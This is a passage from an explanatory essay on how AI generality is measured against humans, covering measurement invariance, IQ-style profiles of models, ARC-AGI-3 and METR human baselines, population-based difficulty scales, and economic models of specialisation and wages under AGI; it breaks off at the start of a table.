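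Fourati argues that human data support a stricter rule, because people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others, and because limits on working memory or speed can hold back reasoning. Those limits are relevant, but the correlation between abilities doesn't show that strengths can't offset weaknesses. If most people's scores are fairly even, the ordinary average and the geometric mean will rank people in much the same way, so the data can't show which is better. The two rules give very different results only for uneven profiles like GPT-5's, which are very rare in people.

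Henry Molaison, an American, lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953. His IQ remained above average, but he needed care for the rest of his life. IQ tests add up scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, so his result didn't reflect his severe disability. But a score of zero would have been equally misleading, since he could still hold a conversation and solve crosswords. Whether other strengths can make up for a weakness depends on the task. For example, a translator who couldn't form lasting new memories could translate a letter but couldn't run a translation agency.

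### Measurement invariance

Even a perfect rule for combining scores would not help if a test measured different things in people and machines. Measurement invariance is the condition that it measures the same thing in the same way in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain it with the one-factor equation plus a baseline score, αᵢ:

score on item i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + error

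Under strict invariance, a person and a machine with the same ability would have the same chance of getting each possible score. A weaker version requires only that the loadings λᵢ be equal for people and machines. If the loadings differ, a high score is not the same evidence of ability in both groups.

In the digit span test, for example, the tester reads out a series of digits and the person repeats it. Most adults can repeat about seven. Someone who can repeat ten probably has a good working memory and will do well on other tasks that involve holding information in mind. For a language model, the digits are usually still in its context when it has to answer, so it can copy them. In the equation, the baseline is so high that every model gets full marks, and the loading is close to zero. A full score then shows little more than that the context is long enough to hold the digits.

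GPT-5's working-memory score fits this explanation. The model earned both points for text, neither of the two for sound, and one of the four for images and video. A person's digit span would have predicted their other working-memory scores better than GPT-5's text score predicted its own.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar difference in their game about finding tokens hidden in boxes. People mainly struggled to remember where they had looked, while models struggled to use information they already had. Eleven people scored an average of 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record, because they have no other memory of earlier turns, but several did badly when they saw the boxes only as images. In one condition, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the image, although the text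 added no information.

### An average IQ made of extremes

*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested models on ten tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children. The models had to click and type in a web browser, and the researchers converted their scores using norms for children of different ages. These are the results for two of the models against the norms for 16-year-olds, on the usual IQ scale, where 100 is average and about two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115.

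| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 137 | 106 |
| Working memory | 167 | 167 |
| Fluid and visual reasoning | 52 | 72 |
| Processing speed | 68 | 45 |
| Full-scale IQ | 103 | 95 |

GPT-5.4's overall IQ of 103 is about average for a teenager, but its scores included 52 for reasoning and 167 for working memory, a gap no ordinary teenager has. In a child, the reasoning score would indicate serious difficulty with everyday life, and the working-memory score would be so rare that the norms could hardly measure it. The working-memory score came from only two tasks, digit span and a similar task with letters and numbers, and both models had perfect scores on each.

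Shen and colleagues mainly studied whether a model can imitate a child of a given age, which would be useful in a tutor. They had told the models to act as if they were 16, so the scores might understate the models' ability. However, GPT-5.4 earned 53% of the points when told to be 7 and 52% when told to be 16, which suggests that the instruction had little effect. The low scores for speed and visual reasoning may partly reflect how slowly and awkwardly the models use a browser.

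### Whether human tests keep their structure

Most research that directly tests invariance concerns personality and attitudes. Sühr and colleagues compared how people and GPT-4 answered a personality questionnaire item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%. This is only one item and an old model, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating 100 runs of a single model like 100 people is debatable.

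Broader studies have reached similar conclusions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality and risk-preference tests and compared the models with large samples of people. They concluded that the models' apparent profiles came mostly from the tests. One reason may be that models tend to agree with whatever statements they are given. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite.

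In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral views, then looked at how the models behaved in realistic tasks. The test scores did not match the behaviour, and better scores were sometimes associated with worse behaviour.

These findings don't transfer directly to ability tests, because a model that solves an unfamiliar equation has solved it, whatever the method, while one that agrees it is inventive may not be. There is less evidence on whether such success predicts performance on other tasks, but it also gives reason for caution. Ilić and Gignac could not make AI benchmark scores fit the groupings of CHC theory, and the working-memory results above show that success with text is a poor predictor of success with images.

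### AI-specific tests and the case for the profile

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop tests designed for AI instead. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which might produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. They still consider benchmarks useful for ranking models, but think researchers should start from how models actually differ.

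They also admit that this will be difficult. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample of the population it is for, but it isn't clear whether a model is an individual or a population, or what a representative sample of models would be. New models also arrive so quickly that a calibration could soon be out of date. But researchers can run experiments on models that would be impossible with people. For example, they could lengthen a model's context and see whether its scores improve on digit span alone or on other memory tasks too. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds that a good test should give stable results when researchers reword the prompts, change the available tools or update the model.

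Supporters of the CHC-based test can reply that its profile of ten scores is useful even if the total has no human meaning. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the profile alongside the total for this reason. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, treat gaps in the profile as remaining work and expect ordinary research and engineering to complete most of it. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95% by the end of 2028.

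The reply is strongest where a test directly measures something people need a system to do. GPT-5's failure to remember a name after two days is a real limitation, whether or not human memory works similarly. The essay's claim that AI is "already halfway to AGI" is weaker because it still relies on the total score. The test gives the same credit for remembering the plot of a film as for recognising a musical beat, and there is no reason to think that every point is equally hard to gain or equally important.

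The profile also needs more detail than ten numbers. Khoja and Hiscott's list of remaining work would mislead developers if it included "working memory" as a single item, because GPT-5 had already earned full marks for text. Developers would need to know that the missing points were for sound, images and combinations of the two.

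## Which people should set the human standard

Researchers who score AI by human percentiles, as Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes do, must choose which people to compare it with. Google DeepMind has proposed a broad sample of adults who finished secondary school. METR hired software professionals, and the foundation behind the ARC puzzles paid members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen. The same AI system can look superhuman or mediocre depending on whom researchers chose, how much they paid them, what tools they allowed and how they combined the results.

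### A sample of educated adults

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind propose comparing AI systems with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The people and the AI system would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's developers would not have seen the tasks beforehand. A range of tasks would test each of ten cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, each showing what share of the sample the system beat on that faculty.

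These all refer to one group of people, unlike the percentiles of Morris and colleagues, which refer to adults who already have the skill in question. The group is limited by schooling because much real-world work depends on abilities that formal education develops. This requirement also raises the standard. If adults who finished secondary school scored half a standard deviation above adults in general, a system at their median would be at about the 69th percentile of all adults.

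So far this is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles of invented systems, and they say that good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce.

### Most people are below the median in something

One of those invented systems scores above the human median in all ten faculties. Few ordinary people would meet that requirement, even though it sounds like being roughly as good as an ordinary person at everything.

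If the ten abilities were independent, a person would have a one-in-two chance of being above the median in each, and the chance of managing all ten would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Human abilities are positively correlated, which makes all-round success more common. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. Each ability is then the sum of two equally important parts, one shared by all ten and one specific to it:

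ability i = (shared + specificᵢ) / √2

A person is above the median in ability i when specificᵢ is greater than −shared, so they are above it in all ten abilities when −shared is lower than all ten specific parts. These eleven numbers are independent and come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the lowest. The probability of being above the median in all ten is therefore exactly 1 in 11.

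| Correlation between every pair of abilities | People above the median in all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

Scores on single mental tests often correlate with each other at around 0.4. Faculties measured with several tests each would probably correlate more strongly, because averaging removes some of the noise. But even at 0.7, five people in six fail the standard that the machine would be held to.

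Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median in even one faculty shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". If scores on the ten faculties had correlations of 0.5, the same would be true of ten in every eleven people. They also say that a system above all ten medians matches at least half of the human sample. This is right for each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. Out of every eleven people, a system exactly at every median would beat one at everything, lose to one at everything, and be better than each of the other nine at some things and worse at others.

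The top profile, at the 99th percentile in all ten, is far more extreme. Under the same assumptions, only about 1 person in 100,000 would reach it, so a study with thousands of participants would probably include no one who did.

The median can still be a good target for a machine, since developers might reasonably want its abilities to be more even than a person's. But falling short of the median doesn't show that a system is less general than a typical person. A standard that most people meet would have to be much lower, such as the 5th percentile, which about three people in four would exceed in all ten abilities.

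### Software professionals against the clock

METR wanted to measure how long a task AI can complete, so it needed people who could do the tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These professionals had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A model's "time horizon" is how long these people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For o3, a leading model in early 2025, it was about 110 minutes.

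Even among professionals, the choice of person matters a lot. Kwa and colleagues took a few real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and gave them to both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, presumably because the contractor first had to find out how the code worked, not because they were a much worse programmer. A model that could just about fix this bug would have a time horizon of 5 minutes if measured against the maintainer and 81 minutes if measured against the contractor. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better, so METR's horizons are best read as comparisons with a competent newcomer.

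The human times also leave out failed attempts. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues averaged the times of those 286. They acknowledge that this makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what models can do.

### First-time players of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To test this, the foundation needed people with no relevant experience. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of 135 small games without instructions, played on a grid of coloured squares. Players must work out what the controls do, what the aim is and how to achieve it. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so players would need little beyond basic ideas about objects, space and simple physics.

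The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, in 2,893 attempts. About ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level at first sight. An AI system's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The score on a single level can slightly exceed 100%, and later levels count for more.

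The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 was originally the second-best player on each level. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to the median player, because one lucky run could otherwise set the standard. ARC Prize takes the median only of people who completed the level, so the median player may not be typical of everyone who attempted it. In one public game, only 2 of 12 players finished the last level, and the slower of those two is the "median human" for that level.

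When the test launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Smaller models remained far behind, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%.

GPT-6 Astra, the first model to score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It accepts that Astra passed human level by this measure but doesn't call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Astra also cost more than people did. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each success.

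### Average, best and pooled performance

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. This is true of people collectively because the designers revised or dropped any game that fewer than two players solved. Across the published results for the 25 public games, however, individual players completely solved a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and these games are deliberately easier than the private ones used to score AI.

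The LessWrong post *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated* points out that the "100%" for humans on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the test, was also pooled. It estimates from the foundation's chart that the average participant solved at most about 53% of the tasks used to score AI.

| Test | Average participant | Solved by someone in the group |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | 64% | 99% (at least one of ten people) |
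| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | 53% or lower | 100% (at least two of nine or ten) |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 42% | 100% (at least two of ten or more) |

So a model that solved 70% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks would be well above the average participant and well below "humans". The first comparison is with a person, while the second is with a group in which each task goes to whoever can do it, a standard closer to economy-level AI.

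Pooling also allows some very hard tasks to count as solvable by humans. If only one person in nine could solve a particular game and ten people tried it, there would be about a 31% chance that two or more would succeed, which is enough for the game to qualify.

One problem with using the best individual is that the standard rises with the number of people tested. The best of ten people chosen at random is typically around the 93rd percentile, and the best of 500 around the 99.9th. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in their sample, but preferred the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

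The average human score, reported with its spread, is the right comparison for a claim that AI has reached the level of an ordinary person. Pooled scores are useful mainly for checking that a task is possible. Someone deciding whether AI can replace a specialist needs the specialist's score.

### Pay, effort and tools

A low human score may also mean that people didn't try very hard. ARC-AGI-3 players had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game than by persisting with it. The foundation excluded the sessions of players who did this most blatantly. The remaining unsuccessful attempts had a median length of 5.9 minutes, although players could have continued for at least 20. The 42% is therefore probably lower than the same people would have managed without a financial reason to move on.

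Kwa and colleagues had a similar problem. Their pay scheme encouraged contractors to make a quick guess or give up early and start another task. The contractors' time horizon, calculated in the same way as the models', was about 1.5 hours, although they were paid to spend up to 8 hours on each task. By this measure, o3's time horizon of 110 minutes was already longer than the professionals'. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low, and it is hard to believe that skilled engineers are unreliable on tasks longer than an hour and a half.

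Tools make an even larger difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own system, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning. Human players had no notepad, but this may not have put them at a disadvantage, because people can remember the previous level without notes and a model may need them.

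Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tested how much the setup matters on the 25 public games. Claude Opus 5 went from 40.68% with the official setup to 100% with theirs, which stores every image of the game and lets the model look back at any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.33% to 99%. In the official setup, that model had received the game as rows of numbers, while people saw coloured squares. Simply replacing the numbers with pictures raised its score to 47.32%. ARC Prize says that humans and AI "received identical information", which may be true, but most people would find the games much harder as a table of 4,096 numbers. (With the rest of the new setup in place, Han and colleagues found that numbers worked nearly as well as pictures.)

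Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tools as the AI system. This works well for a search engine or a calculator, but less well for memory aids, which may give the model something people already have. Researchers can at least report results with and without each tool, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses.

### Scales based on the whole world

All these studies compare AI with a particular group. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) instead use human data to decide how difficult each question is. A test score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the test was. They want scales on which each level of difficulty corresponds to a known share of the world's population, so that researchers can place any person, group or AI system on them.

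The difficulty level L of a question is:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of all living people who would answer correctly, and B is the factor by which that share falls with each level. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers estimated p in several steps:

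1. They collected text-only questions with known success rates from five sources: the PISA and TIMSS school assessments, an open set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, a set of questions for testing language models that 189 British and American residents had also answered.
2. A language model rated how much each question demanded of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, using written rubrics with levels from 0 to 5.
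3. Other language models received the question, a description of the people who had taken it and their success rate. They then estimated the rate for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA could work out a man's walking speed from a formula, and the models had to say how many people of all ages and countries could.
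4. For each kind of demand, the researchers fitted a line relating the rubric levels to the estimated difficulty. The slope of the line gives B.

The original rubrics assumed that B was about 10 for everything, but the estimates varied widely.

| Main demand of the question | Estimated B | Fall in the success rate from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | About 1,000-fold |
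| Attention | 17 | About 300-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26-fold |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 3-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 2.6-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6-fold |

An AI system at level 3 in both attention and comprehension would look balanced on the old scales. On the new scales, that level of attention would be rare among people, and that level of comprehension would be fairly common. Romero and colleagues also report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

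These numbers are provisional. Each line is based on at most five averages, and some fit poorly. The line for social cognition sloped the wrong way, apparently because there were too few hard questions. Excluding anything with a picture probably also distorts the scale for spatial reasoning.

The largest assumption is that language models can predict how people around the world would do. Romero and colleagues tested this by having models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup. On ICAR, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 for assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, which covers dozens of countries, the errors were 12 to 16 points, compared with 12.9 for making no adjustment. The models helped with a fairly uniform group of test-takers but hardly helped, or made the estimates worse, where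 countries differed. Their predictions correlated at about 0.59 with the real results for a group of mostly Western countries, including the United States and England, but at only about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. An estimate for the whole world depends most on adjusting for differences between countries, which is where the models did worst.

Romero and colleagues don't treat the average person as a goal for AI. They think the idea of a standard human capability is behind "blurry concepts" such as AGI. They also note that a sample of everyone alive includes babies and people with dementia, so matching its average might be easier than matching healthy, educated adults. They compare their method to basing a unit of length on the average human foot. People can use that unit to measure feet, tables and roads, but it doesn't determine how long those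 things should be.

Choosing a population is only partly like choosing a unit of length, because it can change which questions are harder as well as the size of the unit. A table that is longer than another in feet is also longer in metres, but a question that is harder than another for one population may be easier for a different one, for instance because schools there teach the topic earlier. The choice can matter even more for machines, since the conditions that were difficult for most of the models Haznitrama and colleagues tested were not the same as those that were difficult for people.

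## Economic theory of why people specialise

Most people spend their working lives in one or two occupations. Economists can explain this division of labour without assuming that people's minds differ. In several of their models, identical people who could each learn any job still end up in different ones because they produce more that way. The division of labour therefore need not be further evidence for LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised.

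### Practice, training and coordination

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the division of labour. His example was a pin factory that split making a pin into eighteen operations. Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh (2004), in *Specialization under Uncertainty*, list his three reasons that dividing labour raises output: workers get better at a task by repeating it, they lose less time switching between tasks, and it is easier to invent a machine for a single task.

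*Specialization and Human Capital* (Rosen, 1983) gives a fourth reason to specialise, which is that learning a skill has a fixed cost. A surgeon's training costs the same whether the surgeon later operates every day or once a month. Suppose a career lasts 70,000 hours, including training, and each profession takes 10,000 hours to learn. Someone who learns one profession has 60,000 hours left to practise it, so each hour of work requires 10 minutes of training. Someone who learns two has 50,000 hours left, so each hour of work requires 24 minutes of training. Someone who learned seven would have no time left to work, however talented they were.

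Concentrating on fewer skills may also make learning more efficient. In *Earning More by Doing Less*, Alon (2018) finds signs that American school and college curricula narrowed in this way from 1870 to 2000, and estimates that specialisation explains about 29% of the rise in graduates' extra pay.

People specialise less than these advantages alone would suggest. Adam Smith thought the main limit was the size of the market, since a village can't keep a hand surgeon busy. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992) argues that the cost of coordinating specialists usually matters more. It asks why the pin factories of Smith's time didn't merge and divide the work further. Most paediatricians in a city treat all the common childhood illnesses. They would learn more about one disease by treating nothing else, but parents often don't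 know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such specialists.

In Becker and Murphy's model, a team of n identical workers divides a fixed set of tasks equally. Every task is essential. The net output per worker is:

y = A × H^γ × n^θ − λ × n^β

The symbols have the following meanings:

- H is each worker's general knowledge, γ is how strongly it raises output, and A is the level of technology.
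- n^θ is the gain from specialisation. In a larger team, each worker has fewer tasks and more time to become good at each.
- λ × n^β is the cost per worker of coordination problems such as misunderstandings and shirking. Since β is larger than θ, these costs eventually outgrow the gains.

With invented numbers, output per person in a team of n people might be y = 10√n − n. One person working alone would produce 9, a team of 25, the best size, would produce 25 each, and a team of 100 would produce nothing because coordination would use up the entire gain. If greater knowledge doubled the first term, the best size would rise to 100. Becker and Murphy use this effect to explain why specialisation has grown along with knowledge. They estimate that at most 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians by the time they wrote.

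Risk also limits specialisation, because a person with a single skill suffers if demand for it collapses. Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh model two industries whose productivity rises and falls unpredictably. The workers start out identical, but some always specialise completely, and if the swings are large enough, others learn both skills as insurance. An economy can therefore have both specialists and generalists even if everyone starts with the same ability.

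### Comparative advantage

Differences between people give them another reason to specialise. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Each should produce more of the goods in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning those it can make by giving up less of other goods than the other country would. The same reasoning applies to a person and a machine.

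| | Reports per hour | Analyses per hour | Cost of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 20 | 2 analyses |
| Person | 4 | 2 | Half an analysis |

Suppose a firm has eight hours of a machine's time and eight hours of a person's, and needs 32 reports. If the machine writes the reports, it has 4.8 hours left, enough for 96 analyses, and the person does another 16, for 112 in total. If the person writes the reports, the machine can do 160 analyses, so the firm gets 48 more by giving the reports to the person, even though the machine writes them faster.

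If writing reports and doing analyses were the only jobs in the economy, this machine would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, because it would outperform people at all economically valuable work. The person would still have a full-time job, because the division of labour depends on comparative advantage. Employment figures therefore can't show whether a machine meets the Charter's definition, which concerns absolute performance.

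In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, Togelius (2024) objects to the Charter's definition because work becomes less valuable when machines take it over, and people invent new work, as they did when farming came to need few of them. Togelius considers it preposterous to claim that any technology would outperform people at work they invented in response to it. The history of farming doesn't rule out machines being better at the new work, since people might do it only because machines have something more valuable to do, as in the example. The history does support Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that the list of valuable tasks keeps growing.

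Comparative advantage can also give the wrong answer when tasks depend on one another. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues consider work done in a series of steps, where a person has to check what AI produces before doing the next step by hand. Suppose there are three steps and each check takes 5 minutes. AI nearly always gets the first and third steps right but gets the second right only half the time. A person can do the second step in 6 minutes. Taken alone, that step should go to the person, because AI would need two attempts on average, which take 10 minutes to check. But splitting the work this way takes 16 minutes of human time, 10 for checking the first and third steps and 6 for doing the second. If AI does all three steps and the person checks only the final result, AI needs about two attempts on average, which take about 10 minutes to check.

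Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on how people use Anthropic's models. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do the step where it also did the neighbouring ones, so it can end up doing a step that a person would do better.

### What an occupation reveals about ability

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy used comparative advantage to explain how workers sort themselves into occupations. In such models, according to Neal and Rosen's *Theories of the Distribution of Labor Earnings* (1998), workers choose the best career available to them.

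Suppose Ann could earn $50 an hour as a lawyer or $40 as a carpenter, while Ben could earn $15 as a lawyer or $25 as a carpenter. Ann becomes a lawyer and Ben becomes a carpenter, although Ann is better at both. Official statistics would record only Ann's $50 and Ben's $25. They would look the same whether Ann could have earned $49 as a carpenter or had no carpentry skills at all. Her occupation shows that law was her best-paid option, but not how many other things she could do or how well.

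If carpenters' rates rose by 30%, Ann could earn $52 an hour as a carpenter and might switch, without any change in her abilities. *Labor Market Polarization and Inequality* applies a model in Roy's tradition to the period since 1980 and finds that changes in the pay for different skills substantially affected how many people worked in each occupation.

Occupations are an imperfect guide even to relative skill, because people can't always find the job that suits them best. *Sector-Specific Human Capital and the Distribution of Earnings* (E. Smith, 2010) shows that people specialise more in what they learn when they are more likely to find their preferred job, because their training is less likely to go to waste.

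Roy's model takes people's different talents as given. Becker and Murphy instead believe that specialisation creates most comparative advantages, so that Ann is a better lawyer than Ben mainly because she went to law school. They have "no doubt" that such acquired differences matter far more than inborn ones, but they assume this rather than test it. If they are right, people's occupations mostly show what they have studied. If talent matters more, occupations also show something about aptitude. Either way, Ann's career does not show that her intelligence is narrow. A machine that matched her only in legal work would match what she does for a living, but not everything she can do.

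### Short lives and software that can be copied

The seven-profession example depends on careers being short. Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that this limit matters more as knowledge accumulates, because each generation of inventors has more to learn. Inventors can study for longer or narrow their expertise, but either response reduces what one person can achieve, and they rely more on teams.

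Software may not have this limit. Suppose that training an AI system in 100 professions takes the equivalent of a million hours, and that its owners then run a million copies. That averages one hour of training per copy, and every copy knows all 100 professions. Such a system could have much broader skills than any person without being better at learning, because its developers only had to train it once. Human specialisation is therefore weak evidence that machines should specialise.

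El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, recommend specialised machines. They point out that narrow, repetitive work bores people and can damage their health, which isn't a concern with software. They also cite Adam Smith and Ricardo as evidence that specialisation makes producers more competitive. This economic argument is weak for machines that developers can copy cheaply. The workers in Ricardo's countries had limited hours, and Smith's workers each had to learn their task by practice. Comparative advantage can still show which existing machine should do a job when computing power is scarce, but not whether developers should build narrow machines.

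A better economic reason to build a specialised model is that it may be cheaper to run. For example, suppose a general model costs 1 cent per answer, while a specialised model costs a tenth of a cent per answer plus $1 million to develop. The specialised model saves money only if customers want more than about 111 million answers. In that case, the size of the market limits specialisation among machines, as Smith argued it does among people.

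El-Mhamdi and colleagues' engineering arguments are stronger, because they don't depend on human lifespans. Developers train general models on varied data from across the internet, which makes private or malicious material harder to spot. Engineers can also test a component more thoroughly if it has only one job. Programmers rely on SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, partly because experts have studied this one narrow tool for decades. A narrow component also needs fewer permissions. If attackers take over a translation program that can't open other files or connect to the internet, they can do less damage.

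The main technical objection is that learning many things together can improve accuracy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss Stein's paradox, a statistical result about estimating three or more quantities. Combining all the data can give a lower total expected error than estimating each quantity separately, even if the quantities are unrelated. They reply that the combined method may need much more computation, and that the result assumes the data are safe to learn from. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so a hospital that cares about a single quantity might still prefer a specialised estimate.

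Their proposal is more modest than it sounds, because they call a system specialised if it offers outside users only a few services, however complex it is inside. A company could train one broad model and sell it as a translator, a proofreader and a tax adviser, each with its own limits. This would keep the benefits of broad training and make each product easier to test, but it would not remove malicious material from the shared training data.

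### Wages when machines can do all the work

Comparative advantage gave the person in the earlier example a job writing reports, but it didn't guarantee good pay. Suppose anyone can rent as many of the machines as they like for $1 an hour. A machine writes ten reports an hour, so a report costs at most 10 cents. The person writes four an hour, so they can earn at most 40 cents an hour. Analyses would pay at most 10 cents an hour, so reports are still the better choice.

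*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends this reasoning to an entire economy. It defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit. This is economy-level AI, but it doesn't require machines to do each job as efficiently as people, so a machine that needs an enormous amount of computing power to replace a therapist still meets the definition.

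In the long run, the pay of people who compete with machines is:

wage = A × CEU

A is the value of what one unit of compute can produce. CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to replace the person in the task where replacing them takes the most compute. In the example, an hour of the person's report writing saves 0.4 machine-hours, so they earn 40% of the price of a machine-hour.

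Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Restrepo argues that this is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which might seem to imply that people and machines should stick to separate tasks. In that theory, a sufficiently large producer makes both of the goods being traded. For example, once customers want more reports than people can write, machines have to write the rest. Some supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, may remain entirely human, but it pays less than the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers, since otherwise firms would automate it.

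Labour's share of income then falls towards zero even if wages don't. If there are a million people, each worth 0.4 machines, and a million machines, people earn about 29% of all income. With 100 million machines they earn 0.4%, though each person's wage is unchanged.

Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AGI. If they weren't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and earn their old wages there. In the example, 40 cents an hour might not be as bad as it sounds, because it buys four reports or eight analyses, and the person could produce only four reports or two analyses alone. It might not buy much food or housing, though, if machines also need the land. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument about wages works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or other resources are scarce too, he argues, the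 combined income from wages and all scarce resources would still rise, but that would not help a worker who owns no land.

In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers would benefit. Materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth. Restrepo also starts from an economy with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from some automation, so further automation could leave them worse off. Thompson and colleagues cite historical evidence that wages fall when machines mainly take over workers' most expert tasks. They add that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay workers less than they contribute.

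Even if total wages rise, pay in some occupations can fall. Restrepo finds that if a shortage of compute delays automation, pay adjusts gradually because workers have time to move to other tasks. If a lack of better algorithms causes the delay, a breakthrough can automate the last task that a group of workers can do. Their wages, which their scarcity had kept high, then drop at once.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace all human work, since sports fans want to watch people compete. But they show that output can grow without limit if machines can do a large enough subset of tasks. An AI system could therefore transform the economy without meeting a definition of AGI that requires it to do every job.

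## Economic models of teams competing with general AI

Most tests of AI compare one system with one person, but an employer usually has to choose between teams. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models that choice. In the model, people with different strengths can form a team that outperforms copies of an AI that matches the average person. The paper calls this mosaic intelligence. The size of the advantage depends heavily on what "average" means and on whether the AI copies can specialise too.

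### Coders, writers and coordinators

Their worked example has 14 people and two kinds of work.

| Role | People | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination | Competence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
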